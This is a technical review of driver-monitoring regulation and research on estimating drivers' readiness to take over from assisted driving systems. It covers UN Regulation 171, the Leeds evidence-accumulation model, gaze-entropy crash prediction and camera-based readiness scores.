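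How long a driver must look back at the road matters as much as how long they may look away. Regulation 171 requires a "sufficient duration" that depends on the situation and is at least 200 milliseconds, the length of glance that reset the warning in the San Antonio Ford. Manufacturers must also address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look back. They decide how to do this, so the regulation's effect on a driver like the one in San Antonio would depend on the manufacturer.

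### Amendments that let drivers let go

The first set of amendments to Regulation 171 allows systems to skip hands-on requests, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R171*, 2024). The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 under a United Nations treaty notice (2025). A hands-off system must still monitor the driver's gaze, which becomes its main evidence that the driver is supervising.

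The committee that votes on these regulations adopted a second set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The new rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers can take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere.

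ETSC objects that looking towards the road "does not guarantee cognitive readiness", because current eye tracking cannot detect whether the driver's mind is wandering. The evidence on mind wandering supports this objection. But the objection does not show that hands-off driving is worse than hands-on driving, because a hand on the wheel is also poor evidence that the driver is paying attention.

In January 2026, China's representative on the UN working party asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough, and Norway's representative asked much the same, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the task force replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which left the question open. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres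 started by the car would bring Level 2 too close to full automated driving.

The working party has since proposed extending hands-off driving to motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), went forward for a vote in November 2026. It would require the car to prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ended, and would keep the minimum look back at the road at 200 milliseconds.

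### Three stages of alerts in the United States

American manufacturers choose their own timings, because the United States has no equivalent standard. ISO describes a typical sequence, based on experts' assessments of cars on sale in 2025:

1. The car decides that the driver is not watching the road and gives a visual, audible or vibrating alert. The alert stops when the driver looks back, and the system can stay on throughout.
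2. If the driver still does not look back, the car gives a stronger alert and asks for hands on the wheel as well. The driver has to switch the system on again to continue using it.
3. If that fails, the alerts become stronger still. The car may slow to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, and the system remains unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

The penalties grow with each stage, but a driver who responds to the first alert avoids all of them. The San Antonio driver received two first-stage alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash and never had to put his hands on the wheel. A system that also counted how often a driver needed reminding could respond to repeated lapses as well as individual ones.

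Applied to the four drivers, these sequences should eventually wake the sleeper or stop the car, and should get the phone user to look up. They would not alert the daydreamer or the confident driver unless the system also required hands on the wheel. Even then, both could keep their hands on the wheel without noticing the lorry or deciding to brake.

### Looking back and paying attention

An alert can change where drivers look without making them readier to act. Studies of everyday driving can partly test this, because participants use production cars with working alerts, which many experiments lack.

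The alerts do not keep drivers engaged all the time. The 16 Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as soon as they switched on a system designed to keep their hands on it. Mueller and colleagues also studied Tesla drivers, who received hands-off warnings so often that many evidently put their hands back and later let go again. Mütze also cites Dunn and colleagues, who found that drivers accustomed to such systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. The automation may not account for the whole difference, because people tend to use these systems on easier roads, where they might risk more distraction anyway.

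Drivers may get repeated warnings because they comply with each alert and then return to what they were doing, or because each alert restores their attention for only a minute or two. Records of drivers' hands and glances cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to see whether drivers also check their mirrors more after an alert or respond sooner to the next hazard.

The Swedish track study measured how drivers responded to a hazard, although not in everyday traffic. Its reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

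ISO outlines a sequence of four checks for monitoring systems that would reveal such a result. Developers would first establish what drivers do wrong without monitoring and how risky it is. Second, they would test whether monitoring reduces that behaviour. Third, they would test whether the car and its monitoring together improve safety in realistic, difficult scenarios. Finally, they would look for an effect on public roads. The reminders on the Swedish track would pass the second check, since drivers looked at the road more, but could still fail the third. For the last check, studies of crash and insurance records have so far found neither benefit nor harm from using Level 2. Measuring the alerts' effect would require separate figures for cars with different monitoring systems.

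## The Leeds model: readiness as a threshold that depends on the situation

The 2025 ISO specification describes a ready driver but does not set a minimum level of readiness. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, proposed a way to calculate that minimum for a given hazard. In their model, the minimum rises when the driver has less time or when the scene takes longer to understand. Three of the five researchers work at the University of Leeds and two at Seeing Machines, a driver-monitoring company that funded the work. They intend the model to help engineers choose limits for a monitoring system, not to run in a moving car.

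### Resources, demands and a deadline

The Leeds model builds on three earlier ones. In *Driver Readiness Model for Regulating the Transfer from Automation to Human Control*, Mioch, Kroon and Neerincx (2017) treated readiness as a supply of mental and physical resources that grows and shrinks during a drive. Mental resources include attention to the traffic, and physical ones include having the hands and feet where they can work the controls. Each situation requires a minimum amount of these resources. They proposed how these factors relate but did not test the model on drivers.

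Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving*, added a deadline. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) summarises their measure as:

availability = time budget − time needed for a safe takeover

If a driver needs six seconds and has eight, availability is plus two seconds. If a more complicated scene raises the time needed to nine seconds, availability falls to minus one second, although the driver has not changed. Marberger and colleagues also allowed for trust, intentions and willingness to take risks, which can affect when a driver acts.

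In *A novel study on subjective driver readiness…*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked drivers in a simulator to rate their own readiness and found that those who felt readier took over sooner and controlled the car better. In their model, a driver's readiness at the moment of the takeover request determines how likely the driver is to recover control in time.

Under all three models, a driver is ready if their mental and physical resources can rise to the level the scene demands within the time budget. Drivers' own accounts fit this view. In *When does the driver feel ready to drive again after automated driving?*, Scatturin, Erbach and Baumann (2021) asked people after a simulated takeover when they had felt ready to drive again, and the answers varied with the person and the situation.

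### Using crashes to check readiness

Researchers cannot observe readiness directly, so they have no true value to check their estimates against. Kim and colleagues relied on drivers' self-ratings, and other teams have asked experts to rate video of drivers. Gonçalves and colleagues object that both methods are subjective, and propose judging readiness by whether the driver avoids a crash.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, already includes a measure of this kind. Engineers rate a hazardous event by how often it occurs, how badly it could injure people, and its controllability, meaning how likely drivers are to avoid harm. Gonçalves and colleagues describe controllability as high if drivers have more than a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a crash, medium from 90 to 99 per cent, and low below 90. Gold, who led the 2013 takeover experiment, argued in a doctoral thesis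 that takeovers would be a key question of controllability and that automation challenged traditional ways of assessing it. In 2020, Mariajoseph and colleagues suggested using controllability to set thresholds for readiness, and the Leeds team adopted the idea.

The percentage means something different in the Leeds model than in ISO 26262. In ISO 26262, it describes a hazard, averaged over drivers. If 99 drivers in 100 are alert and the other is asleep, the event might come close to counting as highly controllable, even though the sleeping driver has almost no chance of controlling it. The Leeds model applies the 99 per cent to a driver in a particular state, so the sleeping driver would fall below the threshold. This standard is stricter, and more useful for a system that monitors one person.

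To apply it, engineers choose a hazard that the automation cannot handle and reproduce it in a simulator. They record each driver's state before the takeover request and note who crashes. They then look for the lowest readiness that gives a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the crash. If they only counted crashes, they would need 299 independent takeovers without a crash at each level of readiness to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a crash is below 1 per cent. A mathematical model lets them estimate the threshold from fewer drivers, provided its assumptions are sound.

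### From measurements to a minimum

Psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to explain quick decisions. In these models, a person takes in uncertain information bit by bit until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Because the process is noisy, the same person's response time to the same hazard varies, and a few responses come very late, which matches the long tail in takeover times.

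Gonçalves and colleagues treat readiness as a head start. At the moment of the takeover request, the driver's readiness *R* is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Each *m* is a measurement of the driver's mental or physical state, such as where they have been looking or whether their hands are near the wheel. Each *w* is that measurement's weight, which researchers find by fitting the model to experimental data.

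After the request, the driver gains a random amount of evidence *X* at each small step of time. After *n* steps, the total is:

*E* = *R* + *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ

The gains follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Both depend on the scene, and the model assumes that drivers gather evidence more slowly in more complex scenes. A gain can be negative, which lowers the total. The driver brakes or steers as soon as the total reaches 1.

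Suppose the time budget contains *n* steps. The evidence gathered by the deadline then has a mean of *nμ* and a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. For the driver to reach 1 in 99 cases out of 100, the head start has to cover whatever is missing when the driver gathers unusually little. That unusually small amount is the 1st percentile of the evidence:

*A* = *nμ* − 2.33*σ*√*n*

The minimum readiness is therefore:

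*R*min = 1 − *A*

The paper's text calls *A* the 99th percentile, but its equation defines *A* as the amount that drivers exceed 99 per cent of the time, which is the 1st percentile. Using the 99th percentile would base the safety limit on drivers who gather evidence unusually fast.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the standard deviation of each gain is 0.05.

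| Time budget | Mean gain per step | Average evidence by the deadline | 1st percentile | Readiness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.03 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 1.07 |
| 3 s | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 s | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 5 s | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A driver with a three-second time budget has to start almost three-quarters of the way to acting, while a driver with five seconds has to start only about a third of the way. But if the scene is harder to understand and the mean gain falls from 0.03 to 0.02, the five-second requirement rises to 0.82, higher than the three-second requirement in the easier scene. A long time budget therefore does not by itself make low readiness acceptable.

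The one-second result exceeds 1, the level at which the driver would already be acting. No amount of attention before the request would give the driver a 99 per cent chance, so the engineers would have to warn the driver earlier or make the car brake by itself.

The threshold also depends on the required probability. If engineers accepted a 90 per cent chance, which is the lower limit of medium controllability, the three-second requirement would fall from 0.74 to 0.45.

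Suppose a monitoring system scores three measurements from 0 to 1 and gives attention to the road a weight of 0.5, alertness 0.3 and hands on the wheel 0.2. A driver who scores 0.9 for attention and 0.8 for alertness, with no hands on the wheel, has a readiness of 0.69. That is enough for the five-second hazard in the easier scene but not for the three-second one. With both hands on the wheel, the driver's readiness would be 0.89, which is enough for either hazard.

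Because the Leeds formula adds up scores, a high score on one measurement can make up for a very low score on another. With the same invented weights, a wide-awake driver who holds the wheel but pays no attention to the road scores 0.5 and passes the five-second test. The formula has no separate minimum for attention, but engineers could add one to prevent this.

The formula is also slightly stricter than the model, because it counts a response only if the total is at least 1 at the deadline. In the model, a driver acts the first time the total reaches 1, even if it would have drifted back below 1 by the deadline. Counting those earlier responses would lower the three-second requirement in the example from 0.74 to roughly 0.7.

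### A trial on 56 takeovers

Gonçalves and colleagues tried the model on recordings from an earlier experiment at Leeds, in which 28 drivers each had two critical takeovers. The simulated car drove itself at Level 2, hands-off, for 100 seconds while the driver did a 2-back task, which involves listening to a series of items and repeating the one from two places earlier. The task occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free. A yellow steering wheel icon then flashed on the instrument display to show that the automation was uncertain, and the car in front braked hard. The driver had about three seconds to brake or change lanes.

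The researchers estimated readiness from three eye measurements taken before the alert:

- gaze entropy, which describes how unpredictable the driver's eye movements are;
- the distance the eyelids travel in a blink relative to their speed, a sign of drowsiness;
- a running attention score that falls when the driver looks away from the road and recovers when they look back.

None of these measured the position of the hands or feet, so the trial did not test that part of the model. A computer tried 100,000 combinations of the weights, the mean gain and its variance. It simulated each takeover 10,000 times and kept the combination that best matched the drivers' actual response times.

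The simulated response times differed from the real ones by an average of 0.53 seconds. For crashes, the researchers counted a simulated driver who took longer than three seconds to respond as having crashed. Their published counts are:

| | Driver really crashed | Driver really avoided a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation crashed | 3,721 | 2,093 |
| Simulation avoided a crash | 4,512 | 45,874 |

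The paper reports an accuracy of 88.5 per cent, though the counts give 88.2. Because crashes were uncommon, a model that always predicted "no crash" would have scored about 85 per cent.

For takeovers that really ended in a crash, only 45 per cent of the simulations also crashed. This proportion is the recall. When a simulation did crash, the real driver had also crashed 64 per cent of the time, which is the precision. The F1 score combines the two:

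F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score works out at about 0.53. The paper gives it as 0.452, which is actually the recall. At that recall, the model missed more than half of the crashes. For a monitoring system, these are the dangerous errors, because the system would class a driver who was about to crash as ready.

Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the small sample and the rarity of crashes. Judging from the counts, only about eight of the 56 takeovers ended in a crash. They also fitted and tested the model on the same takeovers, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. They present the trial as a proof of concept and say that it cannot show whether the model is precise enough to use, but they conclude that the results support the earlier theories of readiness. A stronger test would compare the model with a version in which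 every driver starts with the same readiness, to show how much the eye measurements add.

### The same drivers with three seconds and with five

Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, looked for warning signs of a crash in a larger simulator experiment. Thirty-eight drivers used a hands-off Level 2 system on a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h), 25 metres behind another car. After about two minutes of automated driving, a tone sounded and a steering-wheel icon flashed red. In the critical events, the car ahead started braking at the same moment, which left either three or five seconds before a collision. In the other events, the car ahead did not brake, so drivers could not assume that the tone meant danger. Each driver completed one drive with the 2-back task and one without.

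The 294 critical takeovers included 29 collisions, all with the three-second budget. About half the takeovers had that budget, so roughly one in five of those ended in a collision. The same drivers experienced both budgets and did not know which event was coming. Their state was enough for the longer budget but sometimes not for the shorter one. This supports the idea of a threshold that depends on the situation, although the events differed in braking as well as time. The car ahead braked at 5.55 m/s² in the three-second events, compared with 2 m/s² in the others.

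The braking times show a problem with the three-second rule in the earlier trial. Drivers who collided started braking after 1.71 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds for those who did not collide. Most of the drivers who collided had therefore responded well within three seconds, so a rule that counts only later responses as crashes would class them as safe. The deadline in the model should be the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision. If that were two seconds into a three-second budget, the required readiness in the worked example would rise from 0.74 to 0.92.

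### Gaze entropy

Goodridge and colleagues divided the driver's view into areas and calculated two kinds of entropy from the two minutes before each takeover request. Stationary entropy measures how widely the driver's gaze is spread:

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where the driver will look next:

−Σ *p*ᵢ Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of looks that fall in area *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area *i* leads to a look at area *j*. For a driver who divides their looks equally between the road, the two door mirrors and the dashboard, the stationary entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four areas. If the driver always checks them in the same order, the transition entropy is 0, because each look determines the next. If every look is equally likely to lead to any of the four, the transition entropy is also 2 bits.

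Drivers with less predictable eye movements were more likely to crash. For a driver who was average on the other measures, an increase of one standard deviation in transition entropy raised the predicted chance of a collision from about 6.5 to about 13.5 per cent. The effect was stronger when the driver's gaze was also widely spread, but a wide spread alone made no clear difference. Looking around widely may therefore indicate a higher risk of crashing only when the eye movements are erratic.

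The estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few collisions. The increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.25, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.7. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that erratic looking might reflect excessive watchfulness that makes the search for hazards inefficient, but they did not test this explanation. They also point out that gaze entropy depends on the scene, since a busy road gives drivers more to look at, and that a car would need a faster estimate than two minutes of recording allows.

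The finding still shows a weakness in rules that only add up time spent looking away. These rules would treat two drivers alike if they looked away from the road for the same total time, even if one followed a regular routine of mirror checks and the other looked away at random.

### Why mental workload made little difference

Mental workload, the amount of mental effort a person is using, did not predict collisions. Goodridge and colleagues estimated it from pupil size, which increases with effort but also responds to light. Consistent with this result, 13 collisions happened in drives with the 2-back task and 16 in drives without it.

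Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, analysed 241 takeovers without a crash by 37 drivers, in what appears to be the same experiment. The task doubled drivers' ratings of mental effort, from 39 to 79 out of 100. It also reduced the sideways spread of their gaze from about 10 degrees to 5.4, and they looked at the mirrors less often. Yet it had no clear effect on how soon they braked or took the wheel, how hard they braked or how much the car later wandered in its lane. It had one small effect on steering, in opposite directions for the two time budgets.

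A camera would have recorded a large change in these drivers' behaviour, but that change made almost no difference to this takeover. One likely reason is that the hazard was straight ahead, where the drivers were already looking. Goodridge and colleagues also suggest that braking is close to automatic when the car ahead rapidly looms larger, so it needs little of the mental capacity that the task used up. Choosing a gap in dense traffic would need more, so mental workload might impair it more. If so, researchers would have to find new weights for the Leeds formula, as well as a new threshold, for each kind of hazard. Gonçalves and colleagues accept that the model must be refitted for every scenario.

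The time budget had clearer effects. Drivers braked after 1.16 seconds when the budget was three seconds and after 1.28 seconds when it was five. With the shorter budget, they also braked almost twice as hard on average, and their lane position varied more afterwards.

These times complicate the Leeds model's assumption that evidence builds more slowly in scenes that are harder to control. Judging by the collisions, the three-second event was much harder to control, but drivers responded to it sooner. They did not expect the event, so they could not have been readier for it in advance. The evidence must have built up faster, probably because the car ahead grew more quickly in their view. Urgency and complexity can therefore change the mean gain in opposite directions, and a single scale of controllability cannot represent both.

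### Why adding artificial crashes misled the models

Only one takeover in ten ended in a collision, and statistical models often predict rare outcomes poorly. Researchers often address this by rebalancing the data until half the cases are collisions. They can discard safe takeovers at random, duplicate collisions, or use a technique called SMOTE to create artificial collisions by blending the measurements of real ones.

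Goodridge and colleagues compared these remedies with leaving the data unchanged. They used four-fifths of the takeovers to fit models that predict the probability of a collision, and tested the models on the rest. A model classed a driver as high-risk if it predicted a collision probability of 10 per cent or more. The "penalised" models shrink the influence of measurements that contribute little.

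| Data used to fit the model | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 91% |
| Artificial collisions added | 9% | 71% |
| Collisions duplicated | 9% | 83% |
| Safe takeovers discarded | 14% | 61% |

Collisions made up half of the rebalanced training data, so when the standard models were applied to real data, they gave nearly every driver a risk above 10 per cent and flagged almost everyone. An accuracy of 9 per cent is about what a model would score by predicting a collision every time.

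Rebalancing did much less harm to the models' ability to rank drivers. Given a random pair of drivers, one who crashed and one who did not, the standard model fitted to the original data assigns the higher risk to the driver who crashed about 73 per cent of the time. With artificial collisions added, the figure was 76 per cent. Ranking alone is not enough to judge rebalancing, because a readiness threshold depends on the actual probability of a crash. A limit of 99 per cent means nothing if the predicted probabilities are far too high. A car that relied on those predictions would also warn drivers so often that they might start ignoring the warnings.

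The best model's 91 per cent accuracy should be read as cautiously as the 88.5 per cent in the earlier trial, because a model that never predicted a collision would have scored about the same. All 38 drivers also contributed takeovers to the fitting data, so the model was not tested on new drivers. Goodridge and colleagues recommend pooling real collisions from many experiments, which would require research groups to share more data.

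### Noticing a risk and deciding to act

The Leeds model uses the same weights for every driver and assumes that all drivers in a given scene gather evidence at the same average rate. A given eyelid opening counts equally for everyone, even though people's eyes normally open by different amounts. Calibrating the measurements to each person could correct this. The model also assumes that every driver acts when their accumulated evidence reaches 1, but a driver who sees the danger and waits for the car to brake needs more evidence than that. Calibrating the measurements would not correct this second simplification.

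Other models let the threshold vary. The model in Dinparastdjadid's *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation* (2020) uses a threshold that falls as time passes, so a driver under pressure acts on less evidence. It predicts both when drivers take over and whether they first brake or steer.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues, in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, go further by dividing the takeover into three parts:

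- the rate at which evidence of risk builds up;
- the amount of evidence the driver needs before acting;
- the time spent on perceiving the scene and moving the hands or feet, which does not depend on the evidence.

Two drivers might both take three seconds to take over, one because they are slow to recognise the danger and the other because they recognise it quickly but hesitate. Clearer information about the hazard could help the first driver, while the second might need training on when to intervene. A hand on the wheel shortens the movement but gives the driver no evidence that the car is about to crash. The Leeds model puts hand position and attention into the same starting total, so it cannot separate these cases.

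Sheng and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 64 drivers, half of them novices. Each driver took over eight times at a construction site, at 40 or 100 km/h, by day or night, and with streetlights either 10 or 30 metres apart. Closely spaced streetlights strengthen the sense of motion. All the drivers used the same simulated system, but half read that it had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the others read that it had needed nine.

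In the fitted model, evidence built up faster at high speed and with closely spaced streetlights. Experienced drivers needed more evidence before acting, so they took over later. Drivers who had read that the car was reliable spent about a third of a second longer on perceiving and moving. The evidence threshold also fell by almost 40 per cent in the two seconds after the request.

Sheng and colleagues describe the experienced drivers' higher threshold as more conservative. In an emergency, however, waiting for more evidence is the riskier choice.

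The researchers decided in advance which factor would affect which part of the process, so the results do not establish that, for example, experience changes only the threshold. The full model's predictions were off by an average of 0.076 seconds, compared with 0.216 when every factor affected only the build-up of evidence and 0.251 when the model ignored the factors. This favours spreading the factors over several parts of the process. But none of the eight versions they compared swapped the roles of experience and reliability, and they calculated the errors on the same takeovers they had used to fit the models.

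Two features of the experiment add to the uncertainty. The request always came 150 metres before the construction site, so drivers had 13.5 seconds at the lower speed and only 5.4 at the higher one, and the apparent effect of speed may largely be an effect of time. Drivers also rated how risky each drive felt, and the model used those ratings to set the strength of the road conditions. Driving experience had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, but speed, lighting, streetlights and the description of the car's reliability did not.

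In the Swedish track study, high-trust drivers noticed the problem about as early as the others but steered later, which looks more like a higher threshold for acting than slower perception. In Sheng and colleagues' model, belief in the car's reliability can affect only the time spent perceiving and moving, so the model cannot represent a driver who has understood the danger and is waiting for the car to respond. Researchers could test this explanation by fitting a version in which trust raises the threshold and checking whether it predicts late responses better than the original in drivers whose data were not used for fitting.

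## Camera-based readiness scores learned from human ratings

The Leeds team checked its readiness estimates against which drivers crashed in a simulator. Researchers can't stage crashes on a public motorway, so in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) asked people to rate how ready drivers looked on video, then trained a model to predict the ratings from cameras and other sensors in the car.

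Their test car was a Tesla Model S, which they describe as conditionally autonomous, or Level 3. Its Autopilot system is only Level 2, however, so the drivers should have been watching the road throughout.

### Rating drivers on video

Deo and Trivedi recorded 11 drivers on California freeways while the car drove itself. Some drivers watched the road, and others talked to a passenger, had a drink, used the central screen or held a phone. The researchers cut the recordings into 260 clips of 30 seconds, a little over two hours in total.

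Five people who could drive and knew how Autopilot worked then rated the drivers' readiness to take control, from 1 to 5, for every two seconds of video. They saw each driver's body from one camera and feet from another. Each rating session began with one clip of a vigilant driver and one of a distracted driver, to show the raters the range. Their instructions mentioned freeway traffic but no particular hazard or time budget.

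All five raters scored the same 20 clips, and two of them scored each of the other 240. One rater rarely gave more than 3, while another gave mostly 3 to 5. To correct for this, Deo and Trivedi adjusted each rating based on its rank among that rater's scores for the 20 shared clips. For example, if a strict rater gave a 3 only to the top tenth of segments, and the top tenth of all five raters' scores averaged 4.8, each of the strict rater's 3s would become 4.8.

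They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the segments:

agreement = *S* / (*S* + *B* + *E*)

Here *S* is the variance between segments, *B* is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and *E* is the remaining noise. On the shared clips, the correction raised agreement from 0.415 to 0.582, which counts as moderate. Averaging over *k* raters divides both *B* and *E* by *k*, so the average is more reliable than a single rating. Its reliability was 0.874 for the clips with five raters and 0.772 for those with two. Most of the data had two raters, so nearly a quarter of the variation in those average ratings came from the raters rather than the drivers.

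Deo and Trivedi averaged the corrected ratings and drew a smooth curve through them, which gave a value for every frame of video. They called this value the Observable Readiness Index.

### From cabin sensors to a score

To predict the index, they first ran existing image-recognition software on each frame, and added readings from infrared sensors on the pedals. This gave them:

- the probability that the driver was looking at each of nine areas, such as the road ahead, a mirror or their lap;
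- the position of the arms, what each hand was doing, how far the hands were from the wheel, and whether the driver was holding a phone, food, a drink or something else;
- the position of ten points on the upper body;
- the distance from the foot to each pedal.

A single frame can mislead, because a driver glancing at the speedometer looks much like one reading a message. The model therefore used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes frames in sequence and carries information from one to the next. It took in two seconds of driving, or 60 frames, and gave each frame a rating *r* and a weight *a*. The weights add up to 1, and the score is:

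*a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*₆₀*r*₆₀

The weights let a brief but informative action affect the score more than its duration alone would. Suppose a driver looks fully ready in 54 frames, each rated 5, and touches a phone in the other six, each rated 1. The plain average is 4.6. If the network gives each phone frame ten times the weight of each other frame, the score falls to 2.9.

Deo and Trivedi tested the model on 56 clips from six drives that they had kept out of training. Each drive had a different driver, and three of the drivers did not appear in the training data. The model's scores differed from the raters' index by an average of 0.449 points.

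| Information used | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Feet only | 1.001 |
| Upper body only | 0.823 |
| Gaze only | 0.581 |
| Hands only | 0.572 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.457 |
| Everything | 0.449 |

Gaze and hands together did almost as well as the full set of inputs. One clip shows why the model needed both. When a driver held a water bottle while watching the road, the gaze-only version rated his readiness too high, the hands-only version rated it too low, and the combined version came close to the human ratings.

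The paper does not give the error for a model that ignores the driver and always predicts the average rating. The feet-only error of about one point gives a rough idea of how a model with little useful information performs, so 0.449 is a real improvement. However, the roughly 50,000 test frames came from only six drives. Deo and Trivedi also report a single error for all six drivers combined, so the model may have done worse on the three who were not in its training data.

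### What the score measures

A model with no error would reproduce the raters' average opinion, including their mistakes. The raters' agreement shows that people share an idea of what a ready driver looks like, but no takeovers were used to test whether the drivers they rated highly would have coped better with a hazard.

The rank correction also makes the index relative. A 5 means that a driver was among those who looked most ready in these recordings, but it doesn't measure the driver's chance of avoiding a crash. To set a minimum score, an engineer would first have to find out how drivers with each score perform in real takeovers.

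Some of the raters' judgments are well supported. Holding a phone lowered the index sharply, and experiments have found that handheld devices slow takeovers. Having hands on or near the wheel raised the index. But the seven drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track while holding the wheel and watching the road would probably have scored high too, because raters cannot see that a driver expects the car to brake.

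Other judgements depended on what the raters thought the driver was doing. Raters tended to give lower ratings when drivers looked over their right shoulder. Deo and Trivedi think this is because the drivers were turning to talk to a passenger. A driver checking the blind spot before changing lanes makes much the same movement.

Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024), in *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, had a similar problem when they applied the rating method to video of drivers' faces. Their two raters gave lower scores for looking at the door mirrors because the people in the clips stared at them for a long time. These people were staring because the makers of the recordings had told them where to look.

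The raters also associated a steady gaze with readiness. In frames rated 5, the sideways position of the eyes varied less than a third as much as in frames rated 1. A steady gaze can be a sign of concentration, but also of mind wandering.

Kazemi and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.363, lower than Deo and Trivedi's. But they trained it on just 15 clips of about 12 seconds each, and these easier recordings may explain the lower error. They also split the data by time rather than by driver, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work on a new driver.

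### Learning from actual takeovers

An alternative to human ratings is to train a model on how takeovers turn out. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, using two simulator experiments with 142 students. While the simulated Level 3 car drove itself, the students did a visual memory task on a tablet. They then had to take over for hazards such as a construction zone, a swerving vehicle or a curve without lane markings. The first experiment had eight takeovers per person and the second had four.

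Du and colleagues classed each takeover as good or bad based on how the student drove. Their model predicted the class from data recorded before the takeover request: eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, scenario type, traffic density and time budget. The best version used data from the last three seconds before the request and was 84.3 per cent accurate. Its F1 score was only 64.0 per cent, and a gap that size usually means a model has trouble with the less common class.

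These labels are based on what drivers did rather than how they looked, but they mix the driver's state with the difficulty of the takeover. In the first experiment, the time budget was either four or seven seconds, so two students in the same state could get opposite labels. Du and colleagues addressed this by including data about the situation in the model's input, but the overall accuracy therefore cannot show how much the predictions relied on information about the driver.

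It may be possible to predict a lot about a takeover without observing the driver. Du and colleagues describe models by Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), who used 753 simulator takeovers to predict outcomes from the time budget, traffic density, lane, task, driver's age and number of earlier takeovers. The models accurately predicted takeover time, time to collision and the probability of a crash in 729 takeovers from five other experiments. None of the inputs measured the driver's state at the time of the takeover, although the task gives some indication of it.

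A model can also appear to predict readiness when it only detects which task the driver is doing. Braunagel, Rosenstiel and Kasneci (2017) predicted whether takeover quality would be high or low for 81 simulator drivers, with 79 per cent accuracy. Du and colleagues point out that the drivers did obviously different things, such as monitoring the road or reading, which made their states easy to tell apart. They therefore gave their own participants the same kind of task at two levels of difficulty. The same criticism applies to the Observable Readiness Index, since a model that detects phones will agree with raters who give low scores to drivers using them.

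Outcome labels also have practical limits. Each takeover produces only one label, while raters can score every two seconds of an ordinary drive. Staging enough hazards usually requires a simulator, where participants soon learn to expect takeover requests. Du and colleagues' simulator also switched the automation off as soon as it issued the request, whereas a Level 3 system should normally keep driving for a while. Some of their takeovers might have been labeled differently if drivers had been given that time.

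In some studies, people rate real takeovers. In *Predicting takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, drivers rated their own takeovers, and a model predicted those ratings with 70.2 per cent accuracy. Drivers know things that a camera misses, but a driver who never noticed a cyclist may still rate the takeover highly. For *EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, reviewers watched video of 72 people each taking over eight times and classed the takeovers as high, medium or low quality. Unlike Deo and Trivedi's raters, these reviewers could see what the driver did during the takeover.

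In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues from the same laboratory later predicted takeover time as well as the Observable Readiness Index, and found that their models worked with several camera positions. A predicted time is easier to use than a rating because a car can compare it with the time available before a hazard, but it leaves out how well the driver will steer.

### Driver-Net and newer systems

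In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) returned to human ratings but simplified them to "ready" and "not ready". They filmed 30 drivers in the University of Leeds driving simulator with three cameras, placed in front, at the side and over the shoulder. During automated driving, participants could use a tablet or do other tasks. The recordings also include manual driving, when the driver was already in control.

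The researchers selected 540 moments lasting 10 to 25 seconds, giving 1,620 videos from the three cameras. Two experts labelled only the last frame of each, judging whether the driver was ready about two seconds after a takeover request. One part of Driver-Net analyses the video images directly, another tracks head angle, body posture and hand position, and a final stage combines the two. Head angle alone gave 43.2 per cent accuracy, worse than guessing, while the three measurements together gave 86.9 per cent.

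The paper's summary lists an accuracy of up to 95.8 per cent for the complete system, but its results tables list 95.1 per cent on the test videos and 95.4 per cent in cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. The 95.8 per cent figure matches the precision in the cross-validation results.

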